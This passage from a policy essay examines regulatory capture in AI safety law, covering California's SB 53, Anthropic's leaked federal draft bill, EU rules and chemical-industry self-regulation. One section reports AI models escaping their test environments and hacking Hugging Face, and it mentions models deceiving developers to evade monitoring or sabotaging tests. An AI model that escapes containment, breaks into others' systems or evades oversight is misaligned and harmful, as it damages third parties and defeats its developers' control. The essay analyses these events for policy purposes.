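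The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. In July 2025 it still required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies were following their own protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law does not require audits. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and overrode local regulation of these models, according to analysts for the California Legislature. Under the same amendments, companies send the state only confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

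Companies ask for changes like these, and legislators removed audit requirements from the chatbot bill SB 243 in the same month. But the record does not show who obtained each change. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener had reason to trim this one regardless of what the trade associations said.

The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, argued that the bill's demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". That description seems accurate, even though sponsors say such things to win votes. SB 53 made existing practice at the leading companies compulsory. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, that would be weak capture at worst, since the public is still better off with the law than without it.

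### The break-in that the law did not cover

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, none of these incidents triggered SB 53, and the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

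The definition of a critical safety incident largely explains the gap. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone does not clearly fit any of these. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener has since called the omission a mistake.

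On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

OpenAI's reversal is good evidence that a company's position on a rule can change quickly, but weaker evidence that its interests changed. By August the company had already suffered the embarrassment and was rewriting its own safety rules, so a legal duty would have been less of a burden than a year earlier, and it would also have bound competitors. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. It seems to leave out a model that sabotages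 its developer's own tests without touching anyone else's systems, though the separate request on cybersecurity might cover some of that.

The request also came ten days before the legislature finished its work for the year, which left legislators little time to hold hearings on it. OpenAI got credit for the request whether or not legislators acted on it.

SB 53's drafters were thinking about mass casualties, and they wrote definitions that excluded near misses. The first well-known incident came less than eight months after the law took effect, and it was a near miss. This gap is better evidence of the danger of settling a standard early than of regulatory capture. It could have arisen without bad faith, and a company with no influence over the bill might have faced the same definitions.

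This supports the argument for keeping such laws easy to amend. A simple majority can amend SB 53, and from January 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. Requiring a two-thirds vote would have made a correction harder to pass, especially one that OpenAI opposed.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had campaigned for regulation more openly than its competitors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. He proposed mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

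In October, Anthropic faced nearly the opposite accusation. On the 16th, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and AI safety advocates called it too weak. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

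Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) makes the most detailed comparison in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics in a long post. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the post and adds his own objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

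| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Main objection | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, which gives its view no special weight | The court must consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it in use | The power needs protection against abuse, but the bar must not be too high to use |
| Risk that justifies blocking | Imminent; over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Too high | Taken from California law; probably time to reconsider it |
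| Outside evaluators | Register with the department and certify themselves; the AI company may pay them | They will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting; spares child-safety laws | Removes stricter state rules and stops states from suspending a dangerous model | Anthropic will rewrite the clause |

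Under the draft, only three risks could justify blocking a model: biological weapons, cyberattacks and the model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it to the department. The company could pay the evaluator only if the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that this rule would stop a company from buying a particular finding, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. His argument is persuasive because the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed.

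The FRONTIER Act is a useful comparison because legislators wrote it on the same subject months earlier. The bill was not especially strict, and it also would have overridden SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. When Obernolte and Trahan released a first draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's text was even weaker on licensing evaluators and blocking models.

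Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. As in the merged chatbot initiative, the company accepted duties it could budget for but limited what outsiders could do if it failed to meet them. The similarity suggests that readers of a company's draft should first check who can enforce it, although two texts are a small sample and Common Sense Media shared responsibility for one of them.

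Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a court involved. A government that can halt a product without showing evidence can use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz writes that officials had already made an improvised intervention against its model Fable 5. Mowshowitz agrees that this power could be abused, but he wants the government to be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court quickly afterwards, because some mistakes with AI may be impossible to undo.

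Cimino compared the proposed procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary ones, and that even there a court can issue a temporary order before the company has been notified. Fear of abuse also doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the bill includes its instruction about harm. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the court would have to consider the harm an order could do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to consider the harm of refusing one. Calvin thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

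The threshold shows how an early standard can spread. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the figures from California law. In SB 53 they define the disasters that a company must plan for, but in the federal draft they define when the government may intervene, which is much more restrictive. A company can sensibly plan for an event that kills 51 people, but officials would want to act before they could prove that one was imminent. The draft also kept the figures even though the Hugging Face break-in had shown by October what California's definitions missed.

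The federal rules would also have been hard to update. The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and the states would have lost much of their own power to do so. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI argued that a law that displaces state rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Padilla had made much the same objection to OpenAI's chatbot initiative.

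Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, four days after the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Cimino said the new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut a model down. He promised only further discussion of the test for blocking models.

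Cimino also disputed that Anthropic had tried to hand Congress a finished law. He said that congressional offices had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, and that it had shared a translation with a few of them. On 7 December Amodei said he had not read the text. He said that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that the language on pre-emption was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

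In the same post he promised to support mandatory audits, evaluator access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement. He also wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, according to the translation in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report. These commitments go well beyond the October draft. But they are promises about what the company will support, and a company can hold a strict position in public while its lobbyists circulate a milder text, as had just happened, whether or not anybody intended it.

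Critics could force the rewrite only because someone leaked the draft. If OpenAI had proposed its chatbot rules privately instead of filing them publicly as an initiative, Californians might never have seen the first version. In this one respect, ballot initiatives expose a company's drafting to more scrutiny than private lobbying does.

### Research on capture in AI policy

Individual cases like these cannot show how common capture is. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by interviewing 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

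Wei and colleagues also counted the ways in which the experts thought companies exerted influence:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts measure what experts consider important, and an expert can name lobbying without knowing whether it changed a law. The ranking is still informative because the most common answer concerns influence before any vote or negotiation. Anthropic's draft could have had this kind of influence even if Congress had never adopted any of it. Mowshowitz complained partly that a template sets the starting point for everyone else's bargaining.

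Experts' impressions also need to be checked against companies' behaviour. Tran and colleagues studied public comments and found little support for one of these channels, managing information. But companies may exert most of their influence in meetings, where researchers have no documents to count.

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but companies had unequal access to them. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models. Nearly a thousand organisations and individuals took part in the drafting. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that model makers had separate workshops with the experts, while other participants had much less opportunity to influence the text.

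Unequal access is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that the companies got what they wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the final code, published in July 2025, but Meta refused and complained that it went beyond the AI Act.

Like SB 53, the code requires companies to write their own safety frameworks. SB 53 makes them publish the framework in every case, while the code requires only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to deal with the risks. But European officials receive the framework itself and have some power to object if it is too lenient. They can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act. California can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but has little basis for objecting that the framework is too lenient.

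### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Researchers have not yet measured whether self-written frameworks make AI safer. The American chemical industry has a much longer record of self-regulation. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. Members had to take part, but in its first decade the programme had no outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

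Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic releases that factories had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to the more toxic chemicals. Because larger plants usually release more, they compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. They then followed the plants of members and non-members over time.

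Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

Companies chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. Members tended to pollute more than others in their industry at the start, and they may have differed in ways that the data did not capture. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used data up to 2001 and a method designed to correct for this choice. Their result was worse for the programme, with members' plants releasing 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

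The same two researchers did find that membership reduced accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. This finding seriously challenges any general claim that an industry's own rules achieve nothing.

A likely explanation is that an explosion injures a company's workers, destroys its equipment and frightens the public about the whole industry, so its managers already want to prevent one. Much of the harm from routine pollution, however, falls on people who live near the plant. If that is right, self-written AI frameworks should work better against failures that also hurt the developer, such as the theft of a valuable model, than against harms that fall mostly on users or bystanders.

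SB 53 gives the state a sanction that Responsible Care lacked. But King and Lenox could detect the members' slow progress only because federal law made every large chemical plant report its releases in the same units. Under SB 53, each AI company describes its own tests and judges the results against its own thresholds, so nobody can yet compare AI companies this way.
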